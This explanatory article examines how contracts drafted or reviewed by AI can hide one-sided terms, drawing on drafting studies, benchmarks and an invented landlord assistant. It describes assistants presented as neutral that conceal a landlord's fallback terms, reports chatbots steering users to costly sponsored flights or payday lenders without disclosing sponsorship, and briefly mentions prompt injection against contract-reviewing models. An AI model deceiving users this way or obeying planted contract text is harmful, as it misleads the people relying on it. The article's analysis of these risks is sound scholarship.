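# Hidden one-sided terms in AI-drafted contracts

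## How can a contract favour one side without the other noticing?

A one-sided term is a clause that gives one party to a contract markedly more rights, or fewer risks, than the other with no evident concession in return. Such terms are much older than computers, but they now raise questions about artificial intelligence because businesses, law firms and private individuals ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write their contracts, and sometimes ask a second model to check what the other side has sent. A model's draft can favour one party, just as a lawyer's can. "Slant" here means an overall tendency to favour one party, whether in a single draft or across the drafts a tool produces. Most of the conditions that let a slanted contract go unnoticed predate AI. One side writes the text, and the other seldom reads all of it.

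### Who drafts, and whether it matters

Consumers rarely take part in drafting. The seller's lawyers write one form, and every buyer gets the same text. Businesses negotiate more often. One company, the drafting party, sends a text, and the other, the counterparty, sends back changes. Lawyers prize the right to write the first draft. *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (Badawi and de Fontenay, 2019), a study of mergers and acquisitions, opens with advice from a partner at a leading American law firm to "always grab the pen".

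In economic theory, it should not matter who writes the first draft. If both parties know what they want, they should settle on the terms that are worth most to them jointly and strike out a bad clause whoever wrote it. Badawi and de Fontenay tested this on 867 agreements to buy American public companies, signed between 2007 and 2016. Buyers' and sellers' lawyers had written the first draft about equally often. For sales without an auction, the study compared 88 agreements drafted by the seller with 176 similar ones drafted by the buyer. Sellers who drafted first got about three and a half more days to look for a better offer after signing. They also got a more favourable "material adverse change" clause, which lets a buyer walk away if the target's business deteriorates badly. Drafting first brought them little or no advantage on break-up fees, which are plain sums of money.

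The evidence is observational, and the matching covered only six characteristics, such as deal size and industry, so other differences could still explain part of the result. The link was weaker in auctions, where it lost statistical significance once the analysis controlled for year and industry. Still, the pattern makes sense. Executives watch the fees themselves, but only lawyers negotiate the material adverse change clause, and Badawi and de Fontenay think a party in a hurry gives way on wording that is hard to value and takes time to argue over. A later study, *The Value of M&A Drafting* (Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko, 2023), supports the part about hurry. It found that when news of a deal had leaked, which puts the lawyers under time pressure, they edited the template less than in other deals built on the same template.

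Both sides in these mergers were rich companies with expensive lawyers. The first draft probably matters more when it goes to a small firm with little time to review it, but the merger data can't show that.

### Boilerplate and market terms

Much of a commercial contract is boilerplate, the standard clauses that lawyers reuse from contract to contract and that the parties seldom negotiate or read. Negotiators compare a proposed clause with the market term, which is the version usual in contracts of the same kind. Often the only argument they give for a clause is that it is "market".

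Contracts are regular enough that a reader can guess much of what is missing from one. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from signed contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but were right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The experiment concerned how courts might fill gaps, but it also suggests that a reader who relies on the usual pattern will tend to assume the usual term is there without checking, and so may miss an unusual one.

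Which terms count as usual depends on whose contracts are counted. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared 880 vendor forms, 117 customer forms and 289 negotiated agreements, all for low-risk information technology deals under American law. Almost 97% of the vendor forms capped what the vendor must pay if things go wrong, while almost 53% of the customer forms had no cap. Almost 93% of the negotiated agreements had one. The most common cap, in 39% of negotiated agreements, was twelve months' fees, which was also the vendors' most common opening position. About 30% set a higher defined amount, and only 3.5% set a lower one. However, over 75% of the negotiated agreements exempted some kinds of claim from the cap.

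The more recent *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) from Common Paper gives rather different figures. It draws on 16,140 signed agreements, some for cloud software and others for confidentiality or early product testing. Of the cloud agreements, 96% cap liability at one times the fees. Only 10.2% lift the cap entirely for some claims, and 6.9% raise it for some. The gap between Legal Evolution's 75% and Common Paper's 10% is probably due more to the samples than to the years between them. Legal Evolution counted agreements that companies had negotiated, while every contract in Common Paper's data began as Common Paper's own free standard form, which many customers may have signed with few changes. A customer who asks whether an exemption for data breaches is "market" could therefore be told yes or no, with data to support either answer.

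A term that is standard in the market can still favour one side, and an unusual term can be a fair trade for a lower price. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman (2026) interviewed arrangers, borrowers and investors in the market for leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt). They found that precedent settles many of the provisions these parties fight over, and that nobody prices them. If other markets work the same way, a good deal of money changes hands through clauses that the parties never discuss when they negotiate the price.

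### Why so few people read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), the best-known study of whether consumers read contracts, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part.

That number bears on an argument that economists and some judges have used against regulating fine print. They argue that a market needs only an "informed minority" of careful readers, because a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers must offer everyone decent terms or lose the readers. An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), compared the measured share of readers with the theory. In one worked example from the theoretical literature, a third of buyers had to be informed. The measured share was 0.1%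 or 0.2%, counting anyone who kept the licence open for at least one second. The researchers then estimated what one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost sellers, and found that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it. They noted, however, that sellers may still behave well to protect their reputation, and that shoppers opened the licences of small or slightly suspicious companies more often.

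Reading a contract does not always help people understand it. In *Read But Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,500 American homeowners whether a typical insurance policy would cover various losses, and showed some of them the relevant policy text. In three of seven scenarios, people who saw the text were less accurate than people who did not, by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points. Accuracy improved in three others and did not change in one. The researchers suggest, in what they call a speculative explanation, that the passages that reduced accuracy granted broad cover first and took part of it away further down, so readers stopped once they thought they had the answer. Those who saw the text were also more confident. Higher-income and more sophisticated respondents did no better. Insurance policies are an extreme case of this structure, but a commercial contract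 that grants a right in clause 4 and removes it through a definition in clause 1 works in much the same way.

Businesses read contracts more than shoppers do, but less than one might expect. World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024), a survey of 937 organisations, found that nearly half of the smaller companies, those with annual revenue under $1 billion, take no legal advice when they prepare for a negotiation. Limits on liability topped the survey's list of terms that companies negotiate. Yet the law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Why limitation of liability clauses deserve more attention than they get* (2026), complains that companies too often treat the same clause as boilerplate, to tidy up once they have agreed the "real" commercial points. Both can be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times.

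### Where a few words move the most money

Some clauses matter far more than their length suggests. The right-hand column below gives invented but realistic edits.

| Clause | What it decides | A small edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | The most that one party can recover from the other | "Twelve months' fees" becomes "one month's fees" |
| Indemnity | Which party pays when an outsider sues | A promise that bound both parties now binds only the customer |
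| Unilateral change | Whether one party can alter the terms alone | "By written agreement" becomes "by notice on the vendor's website" |
| Automatic renewal | Whether the contract continues if nobody acts | The deadline for cancelling moves from 30 days before renewal to 180 |
| Termination | Who can leave, when and at what cost | The vendor can leave at will, the customer only after a serious breach |
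| Forum | Where the parties must bring a dispute | The customer's local court becomes an arbitrator in the vendor's city |
| Definitions | What the capitalised words in all the other clauses cover | "Data Breach" now means a breach of servers that the vendor owns |

Several of these clauses are ordinary, and the harm comes from their details. Common Paper found automatic renewal in 87% of its cloud agreements, most often with a 30-day window for giving notice. A customer who knows only that a contract has a cancellation clause knows very little, because the required notice varies widely. Lexpert's *Tariffs a significant concern in procurement agreements* reports that 40% of commercial subscription terms that allow cancellation require at least 30 days' notice, and some require 365. Those figures come from Spellbook, a company that sells AI for contract work.

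The liability cap is the easiest term to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a customer pays a software vendor $120,000 a year, and hackers breach the vendor's systems, costing the customer $900,000. Assume the vendor is at fault and the whole loss is of a kind the contract lets the customer claim. The customer recovers the smaller of its loss and the cap, unless the contract exempts data breaches from the cap.

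| Wording | Customer recovers | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of twelve months' fees | $120,000 | $780,000 |
| Cap of one month's fees | $10,000 | $890,000 |
| Data breaches exempt from the cap | $900,000 | $0 |

The second contract differs from the first by a word or two, and the exemption is one more item in a list. Neither changes the price or makes any difference until there is a breach, which is largely why they get so little attention. But their value before a breach is easy to work out. If we assume a 2% chance of such a breach each year, the exemption is worth 2% of $780,000, or $15,600 a year, to a customer who would otherwise have the twelve-month cap. That is 13% of the annual fee, and most purchasing managers would fight hard over a price rise of that size.

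A drafter can also undo the exemption without touching the liability clause. Suppose the clause exempts any "Data Breach", but a definition eleven pages earlier limits that term to breaches of servers the vendor owns. If the vendor rents its servers, as many do, the $120,000 cap applies again. A reader who checks only the liability clause will see the exemption but miss the definition that narrows it.

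Some real disputes over much larger sums depend on these clauses. *Risk Reimagined* (Stanton, 2025), an article on limits of liability, cites the airline Delta's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike relied on the contract's terms in asking the court to dismiss the case.

### What AI adds

A language model can read every definition on every page without getting tired, so in principle AI should make hidden terms rarer. Whether it does depends on who has which model. Access can be unequal in three ways:

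- One side has no model. A tenant reads unaided a lease that the landlord's software drafted.
- One side has a weaker model. A vendor pays for the best system available, and its customer pastes the contract into a free chatbot.
- One side relies on a model that the other controls. A customer asks the assistant on the vendor's own contracting website what a clause means.

The controller of a model is whoever can set its instructions, its training or the documents it works from. This can be the developer, a software vendor or one of the parties. Buying a better model helps the tenant and the user of the free chatbot, but not the customer who keeps asking the vendor's assistant. *Have your AI call my AI*, by the marketing writer Seth Godin (2026), argues that AI has made it much easier to bury unfair clauses, and suggests that the two sides' models draft the agreement together and append their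 interpretations to it. The proposal is sensible except that it overlooks who controls each model. It works if each side really has its own model and the two are about equally good. The same condition applies to AI tools that read fine print for consumers.

Slant can enter an AI-drafted contract by four routes.

1. Model habits: a model can repeat the slant of the contracts it learned from although nobody has asked it to favour anyone.
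2. The controller's choices: whoever controls the model can instruct it, train it or give it a playbook (a party's written list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable positions on each clause) so that its drafts favour one side.
3. A capability gap: the better model finds advantages, or wording for them, that the other side's model fails to catch.
4. Wording aimed at the AI reader, meaning the model that reviews or summarises the contract for the other side: a drafter can phrase a clause to mislead it, or plant text that it will treat as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection.

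First, an AI model can draft one-sided terms without anyone intending it. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small commercial models write thousands of clauses. The drafts often looked professional, but the main weakness in the consumer clauses was that they transferred risk too aggressively, including through broad disclaimers and rights for one side to change the terms alone. This kind of bias can also hurt the person who asked for the draft, as when a customer writes a purchase agreement with a model that favours vendors.

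### Advocacy and concealment

Favouring one's own side is not in itself improper. Lawyers decide how far to tilt a first draft towards their client, and the other side's lawyers expect this and negotiate to correct it. A vendor that writes "we cap our liability at one month's fees, and our price reflects that" is bargaining hard but openly, so the customer can refuse, ask for a discount or buy insurance.

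Pressuring a company to accept a term is also different from hiding the term. In the World Commerce & Contracting survey, 78% of the smaller companies felt pressed to accept unfavourable terms. Many knew the terms were bad and signed because the other company was bigger. That may be a serious problem, but a better AI reader would not solve it, because these companies had already seen the clause.

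An advantage is concealed when it depends on the other side not noticing it. One test is whether the other side would still have signed on the same terms if it had first read one plain sentence explaining what the clause does. If so, the drafting party has merely bargained well. If it would have objected, the advantage was concealed. The redefined "Data Breach" fails this test, as do text that only a machine will read and an assistant that a vendor presents as neutral but instructs to play down the vendor's own risky clauses.

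Ordinary fine print falls between the two. The seller discloses every term but knows that perhaps one buyer in a thousand will read them. Courts have their own tests for when such terms go too far. A slant that comes from a model's drafting habits is even harder to classify, because the party it benefits may be as unaware of it as the party it harms.

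## Do language models favour one side when nobody asks them to?

Language models probably do favour one side in some kinds of contract, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. When asked for a contract without further instructions, they tend to write leases and consumer terms that protect the landlord or the company, but their partnership agreements are fairly balanced. The largest study of model-written clauses measured legal defects, which overlap with slant but are not the same. Another experiment found that a model gave slightly weaker advice to individuals than to organisations, but the experiment used an old model and a single lease. Nobody appears to have directly measured the slant of drafts written for no particular client.

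### Where the habit could come from

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text that includes contracts. Companies post their terms of service, legal publishers post templates, and American public companies file their important agreements with the securities regulator. Lawyers wrote most of these documents, usually for a party that planned to reuse them many times. Individual consumers don't publish their own terms for buying software. Legal Evolution's sample, for instance, had more than seven times as many vendor forms as customer forms. That is one collection from one industry, but vendor forms probably outnumber customer forms on the public web too.

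Someone who asks a model for a software agreement might supply only the parties, the price and the start date. A usable contract has to settle dozens of points, so the model fills in the rest with terms that usually appear in such agreements. If vendors wrote most of those agreements, the usual terms will be the vendor's, even when a customer asks for the draft.

Leaving a clause out also favours one side, because the general law then determines who bears the risk. Almost every clause or omission therefore helps one party a little.

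Some experimental results fit this account. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of their models' success at restoring missing clauses came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. They also accept that a model filling gaps in consumer contracts may give answers that benefit firms. In an older study, the legal scholar Noam Kolt tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on questions about the terms of service of popular American websites. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Noam Kolt article on computational language models reading contracts*, the model did poorly on provisions that favour consumers, which suggested a possible anti-consumer bias. Kolt did not regard the results as definitive. The model may have done poorly because it had mostly seen harsh terms and so misread generous ones.

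But models do not simply reproduce the market term. *ACORD* (2025), a collection of contract clauses annotated by legal experts, compares a clause written by a model with two highly rated clauses from real agreements. The lawyers who edited the model's clause flagged conflicts with other clauses and language that standard contracts seldom contain. Real clauses also differ from one another. One termination clause in *ACORD* lets either party leave on 120 days' notice, while another lets the client leave on 30 days' notice but does not mention the other party. A model trained on both kinds of clause could produce either kind.

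Developers also train their models further after this first stage, to make them more helpful and careful, which could weaken or strengthen the tendency. The training-data explanation is a reasonable inference, but no published study seems to have traced a one-sided clause back to the text a model learned from.

### Thirteen contracts and a farm lease

Williams (2025), in *Generative Contracts*, provides a rare chance to read whole agreements. In June 2023 Williams asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for 13 contracts, and printed all of them with their prompts. Most of the prompts give the parties and the basic deal but not whose side the model is on. Williams wanted to know whether consumers could get usable contracts this way, concluded that they could, and did not score the drafts for slant. Reading them with slant in mind gives roughly this picture:

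| Contract | Terms the prompt did not ask for | Whom they suit |
|---|---|---|
| Home lease | The landlord can end the lease if the tenant defaults, with no matching right for the tenant | Landlord |
| Shop lease | The tenant repairs, insures and complies with all laws, while the landlord promises only the space | Landlord |
| Software licence | The software comes "as is", with most warranties disclaimed | Licensor |
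| App terms of service | The company can change the terms by posting new ones, and can end a user's access without notice | Company |
| Used-car sale | The car comes "as is", with implied warranties disclaimed | Seller |
| Avocado supply | The seller pays for delivery, and the buyer can reject unsatisfactory fruit | Buyer |
| Partnership, two-member company, mutual confidentiality agreement | Equal shares, votes or duties | Neither |

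The other four drafts mix mutual and one-sided terms. In the employment and consulting agreements, for example, either side can end the contract, but only the worker has to keep information confidential.

GPT-4's draft of the home lease favours the landlord, even though the prompt put the tenant first, asking for a lease "for Bob Brown to lease an apartment owned by Alice Apple". Its clause headed "quiet enjoyment" requires the tenant not to disturb other people, although the phrase normally refers to the landlord's promise to leave the tenant in peace. The tenant also pays a $1,500 deposit, but the lease has no terms for its return. California law protects tenants on some of these points regardless of the lease's terms, but a tenant who reads only the lease will not learn about those protections.

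The software licence protects the licensor, an individual named Alice, even though the licensee is a corporation. The slant seems to depend on which role usually supplies the form (landlord, licensor, seller) rather than on the party's size or wealth. The training-data explanation would predict this, although a single draft is weak support. The avocado contract instead favours the buyer, possibly because its prompt described the deal as a purchase by the grocer.

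The car sale shows how easily a user can correct a slant after noticing it. The conversation opened with "I want to sell my used car to my friend", which gave GPT-4 some indication that it was drafting for the seller, but nobody asked for the "as is" clause it included. When the imaginary buyer and seller asked what the clause meant, the model explained it clearly and called it standard for used cars. When they asked for something that protected the buyer better, it offered a 30-day warranty on undisclosed mechanical defects, worth up to $1,000. However, the two were sharing a chatbot, whereas a buyer who receives only the finished contract has to know to ask about the clause.

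The buyer also lost less through the clause than it might seem. Under American sales law, the main implied warranty, that goods are fit for their ordinary use, comes only from sellers who trade in goods of that kind, so a private seller like Alice would not have given it even without the clause.

Williams printed one draft for each prompt, and one draft is weak evidence of a tool's general tendency. A classroom exercise in Hardy's *Incorporating AI into the Contract Drafting Process* (2025) illustrates this. Hardy gave ChatGPT, Claude 3 Opus and Lexis+ AI Protégé, a tool for lawyers, the same prompt and deal terms for a licensing agreement. The prompt named no client. The three drafts were "wildly different".

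Students who graded the drafts said that the Lexis draft left out the licensee's representations (statements of fact the other party can rely on), an omission that helps the licensee. They also said that the Claude draft had no payment provision and that the ChatGPT draft turned some of the promises in the instructions into their opposites. The students were judging quality, but mistakes like these also shift rights from one party to the other, in no consistent direction, so a tool with no overall slant can still produce a badly slanted contract.

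Even-handed wording can favour one side too. No-Till Farmer's *Is an AI-Drafted Contract Better Than No Contract?* reviews an AI-drafted lease of Indiana farmland that let either party end it on 30 days' notice after a material breach by the other. This gave the landlord an unusual power. Landlords there typically cannot end a farmland lease early, because the tenant owns the crops growing on the land. The reviewer gave the lease a B overall and thought it better than having nothing in writing. Checking whether each right has a matching right on the other side, as the table above partly does, would miss a clause like this.

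### A stress test of small models

Narayanan and Singh worked on a much larger scale. They tested four small, cheap models of the kind a software company might build into a high-volume drafting product: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They combined 22 types of clause with 34 "failure modes" (ways a clause can go legally wrong) and three settings (a business contracting with another business, a consumer or a government body).

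That makes 2,244 combinations, or 8,976 clauses from the four models if every attempt succeeded. Qwen failed on some prompts, and the paper reports a total of 8,956 clauses, but its table of risk levels adds up to 8,869. The paper does not explain this gap of about 1%, which is too small to change the results much.

A panel of three models scored each clause on nine qualities, among them legal soundness, completeness, drafting style and the allocation of risk. The scale runs from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or highly likely to cause litigation). The final risk level of a clause is its worst score on any quality:

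R(x) = max s_d(x), taken over all qualities d

Here x is the clause and s_d(x) is its score on quality d. A clause that scores 1 on eight qualities and 4 on risk allocation has an average of 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3, which looks excellent, but this maximum-severity rule rates it level 4. The rule is sound because good grammar does not make up for an unlawful waiver.

Because a clause's final level is the worst of its nine scores, a level 4 clause may have a fault other than being one-sided, so the share of level 4 clauses is not the share of one-sided clauses. Taking the worst score also magnifies scoring errors. If the panel wrongly gave a 4 on each quality 2% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 17% of flawless clauses would be rated level 4 or worse.

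The results by setting were as follows. Only seven clauses in the whole study reached level 5.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business to business | 21.0% | 17.8% | 39.2% | 22.0% |
| Business to consumer | 19.0% | 15.4% | 38.3% | 27.2% |
| Business to government | 31.9% | 17.4% | 31.3% | 19.3% |

The gap of five percentage points between consumer and business clauses is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since there were nearly 3,000 clauses in each setting. Besides the broad disclaimers and unilateral rights to change terms, Narayanan and Singh found weak remedies for consumers and unclear consent to the use of their data for training AI. The paper's samples of bad wording include "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances" and "User waives all legal claims permanently". The samples that clearly favour one side all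 favour the provider, which fits the training-data explanation. However, the researchers chose the samples to illustrate defects, so they do not show how common such wording is.

The models differed a good deal. The next table gives the share of each model's clauses at level 4 or 5.

| Model | All settings | Business | Consumer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
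| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 25.5% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.9% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.4 Nano did no worse with consumers than with businesses, and a larger share of its consumer clauses were ready for use (47.9% against 35.7%). The extra risk in consumer clauses came entirely from the other three models, which suggests that even a small, cheap model can avoid this weakness.

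It is harder to tell how much of the risk comes from clauses that favour one side. Each prompt targeted a particular failure, so the figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user. The paper also does not print the prompts in full, so readers cannot check whether some of them said which party the model was drafting for. If a prompt asked for a clause on the provider's behalf, a model that favoured the provider would only be following instructions.

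A panel of three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also did the scoring. Each model scored the clause, then ranked the others' assessments without knowing which model had written them, and the top-ranked assessment became the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite therefore helped grade its own drafts, but it still had the largest share of high-risk clauses, so favouritism towards itself cannot have helped it much. However, OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS-120B and the winning drafter, GPT-5.4 Nano, and the study does not rule out that a judge prefers drafts from a related model. The protocol called for people to review about 10% of the outputs, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the panel.

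The more basic difficulty is that a clause can be legally defective without favouring either side. One of Qwen's clauses provided that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", which is nearly useless but favours nobody. A liability cap of one month's fees between two companies, on the other hand, can be clear, complete and valid but still very one-sided. Consumer law also forbids some terms that businesses may agree with each other. The same clause could therefore deserve a 2 in one setting and a 4 in another, and stricter law might explain much of the five-point gap even if the models wrote similar clauses for consumer and business contracts.

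Gemini averaged 2.31 for risk allocation, which was better than its 2.53 for legal compliance and 2.60 for stability when the prompt changed, so slant was probably not the main reason for its poor results. The study is good evidence that small models write clauses that put too much risk on consumers, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this happens.

### Weaker advice for individuals?

People also ask models whether to accept a contract that somebody else has drafted. Snell (2026), in *Artificial Incompetence?*, tested whether the answer depends on who the client is. Snell told GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, that it was helping a client lease commercial space. The prompt described the client only as an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit organisation. The model then rated 30 standard lease clauses, one at a time, from 0 (accept)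 to 100 (renegotiate). Snell had drafted the clauses with help from Claude, a rival company's model, and kept them fairly neutral.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single reply would not have been very informative. OpenAI's software can also report how probable each possible reply is, and Snell used the five most probable replies to calculate a weighted average. For an individual client and the clause that describes the premises, the figures were:

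| Reply | Probability | Reply × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7863 | 19.657 |
| 50 | 0.1118 | 5.591 |
| 75 | 0.0697 | 5.225 |
| 20 or 85 | 0.0120 | 0.623 |
| Total | 0.9798 | 31.095 |

The score is 31.095 ÷ 0.9798, or about 31.7. Dividing by 0.9798 corrects for the 2% of probability on replies outside the top five.

Snell repeated this for every clause and client, then subtracted the individual's score from each organisation's score for the same clause. A positive gap means the model's advice to renegotiate was stronger for the organisation than for the individual.

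| Client compared with an individual | Mean gap | Largest gap | Lowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small corporation | 3.98 | 39.28 | −5.82 |
| Large corporation | 2.99 | 22.68 | −8.42 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 3.71 | 29.43 | −5.36 |

All three averages are positive, and the largest positive gaps are much bigger than the negative ones. But many of the gaps are close to zero, and a few clauses account for much of the averages. For the small corporation, the 30 gaps add up to about 119 points, and 39 of those points come from a single clause. Without that clause, the mean falls from 3.98 to about 2.8.

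Snell reads the pattern as possible discrimination and suggests that the model assumes individuals have less bargaining power. The figures do not fit that explanation very well, because the large public corporation has the most bargaining power of the four but the smallest mean gap, and the nonprofit's gap is nearly as big as the small corporation's. The word "individual" may instead have suggested a simpler business with less to protect. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

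Snell acknowledges that the study used one lease and one form of prompt, that the results varied between runs, and that it did not test for statistical significance. Asking for a bare number may also have affected the results. Arbel and Hoffman, criticising a different study, cite research in which the probabilities of a model's first word or word fragment disagreed with its written answer more than 60% of the time. That problem is smaller here because the number was the whole answer, but a model that can explain its reasoning might give different advice.

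GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and no replication on a 2026 model seems to exist. The scores measure advice, not signed terms. Nobody knows whether a difference of four points on a 100-point scale would lead a tenant to act differently, and the landlord would still have to agree to any change. If the effect is real, the most likely result is that more of the landlord's standard form stays unchanged when the tenant is an individual.

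### What the drafting benchmarks measured

The benchmark closest to everyday legal work did not measure whether drafts favoured one side. For *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting* (2025), the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real-world drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time and the AI tools 57% on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 73.3%. "Reliable" meant factually accurate and legally adequate. The study also measured how useful the drafts were and how well each tool fitted into lawyers' work. A clause that favoured the vendor, such as one capping its liability at one month's fees, could score well on all three measures if the instructions asked for it.

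It also found that the lawyers were better than the tools at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. LawSites gives no figure for this, but the finding suggests that a model can concede too much on behalf of the person it is drafting for. Reliance on usual terms could also explain the result, since a market term is a concession if the client could have got something better.

In tasks with high legal risk, the specialised legal tools also gave explicit warnings in 83% of their outputs and the general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. Such a warning could counteract a slant, but it goes to whoever asked for the draft, who may not be the party at risk.

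Smaller comparisons have the same gap. In *LawFlow* (2025), a study of how lawyers set up businesses, a legal expert compared two agreements written by a model with students' versions. The expert preferred one of the model's agreements, partly because it provided for children whom the students had neglected. So a model can sometimes protect people whom a human drafter forgets. Two agreements are too few to show a tendency, and the expert was not assessing whether they favoured one side.

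No published study seems to have asked one model to draft the same contract for each party in turn, and then for neither. This would show whether the draft for neither party falls near the middle or close to one side's version. Comparing that draft with negotiated agreements of the same kind would also show whether the model only matches a market that favours vendors or landlords, or favours them more than the market does.

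## Can whoever controls the model tilt its drafts?

Yes, and a written instruction is usually enough. Lawyers want drafting tools that follow instructions, including instructions to favour the client. This becomes a problem when the tool has been told to favour someone else and the user believes it is neutral or working for them. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots recommended flights and loans, not from contracts. Most models acted against the user's interests after a fairly gentle hint from the company running them. A short request from the user removed nearly all of the effect for flights, but there is no equally simple remedy for contracts.

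### Five points of control

In an invented example, a company that lets flats runs a website where applicants can read the lease, ask questions about it and request changes. It offers them a free "neutral lease assistant" that explains clauses and drafts amendments. The assistant runs on a commercial language model, and the landlord has loaded it with its lawyers' playbook. The landlord and its suppliers can influence the assistant's output at five points.

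| Point of control | Who usually sets it | What the tenant can see |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The landlord, or the vendor that built the assistant | Nothing, unless the landlord publishes them |
| Playbook and clause library | The landlord's lawyers | The clauses that reach the lease, but not the alternatives |
| Retrieved precedents | Whoever fills the document collection | Perhaps a cited document, but not what the collection lacks |
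| Fine-tuning | The vendor, or a large landlord | Nothing |
| The developer's own training | The AI company | Published rules and some test results |

System instructions are text that the operator of a service places ahead of every conversation. AI companies train their models to give this text priority over what the user types. An instruction such as "You act for the landlord and do not advise tenants" is ordinary advocacy if the assistant tells tenants the same thing. The landlord in the example instead wrote "describe yourself as neutral, and do not volunteer changes that would cost us money". A tenant who believes the assistant is neutral has little reason to look for another adviser.

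The playbook turns this general loyalty into positions on particular clauses. Suppose its entry on leaving early reads: "Preferred: no right to leave within twelve months. Acceptable: tenant may leave on paying two months' rent. Do not mention unless the tenant proposes it." A tenant asks what happens if a new job forces a move. The assistant replies that the lease runs for twelve months and contains no right to end it early, which is true. At a rent of $2,000 a month, a tenant who leaves after five months could owe $14,000 for the remaining seven, while the clause that the landlord was willing to accept would have cost $4,000. (Local law may reduce the larger figure by making the landlord look for a new tenant.)

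A landlord's lawyer who kept quiet about that fallback would only be bargaining, since negotiators do not normally reveal what they would settle for. The same silence from an assistant that calls itself neutral is deceptive, because the tenant was relying on it to mention such things. A tool can also leave out terms without being instructed to, if it assembles its drafts from a clause library, a stock of approved wording. If the library has no clause for leaving early, the tool may never suggest one.

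Many drafting tools also search a collection of documents and copy the closest matches into the model's prompt before it writes. If the landlord has filled the collection with its own signed leases, the assistant can truthfully report that a harsh clause appears in nearly every lease it found. Legal Evolution's comparison of vendor and customer forms showed how much such a result depends on the sample. Drafting from one's own precedents is accepted practice among lawyers, but it is misleading for the tool to present one landlord's leases as typical of the market.

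Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. A model fine-tuned on the landlord's past leases will tend to allocate risk as those leases do, even without instructions to. This can be innocent, and a small landlord who rents the assistant from a vendor may not know it has happened. It is deception if the examples teach the model to reassure tenants about clauses the landlord knows are harsh. In both cases, someone who read the assistant's full system instructions would find nothing wrong with them. Whether tests can reveal a bias toward the landlord hidden this way is a separate and difficult question.

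The company that trained the underlying model has the most power over it, but usually the least reason to tilt a lease, because it gains nothing from harsher terms in somebody else's building. It has a more direct interest when the contract is with the company itself or with a business that pays it. Such payments are growing. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. It also notes OpenAI's statement that the advertisements do not influence the chatbot's answers.

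Calling the tool "the landlord's assistant" would remove much of the deception in the example, since tenants could then discount its advice as they would a letting agent's. But the landlord has a commercial reason to avoid that label. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement made people trust an AI system less, even though they had asked for the advertised product.

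### Sponsored flights and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a travel website as its test case. The researchers gave 23 models system instructions that suggested prioritising flights from sponsoring airlines but left room to disregard the suggestion. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, one of which was sponsored and almost twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

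In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models suggested a sponsored alternative anyway, and the researchers recorded how often these suggestions failed to disclose the sponsorship. In a third test, the customer was in serious financial trouble and the companies were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The instructions told the model to promote the lenders when necessary for the user's benefit.

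| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Left out the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the most protective of these models on price and the only one tested that almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed a sponsorship. So a model that does well on one measure may not do well on another.

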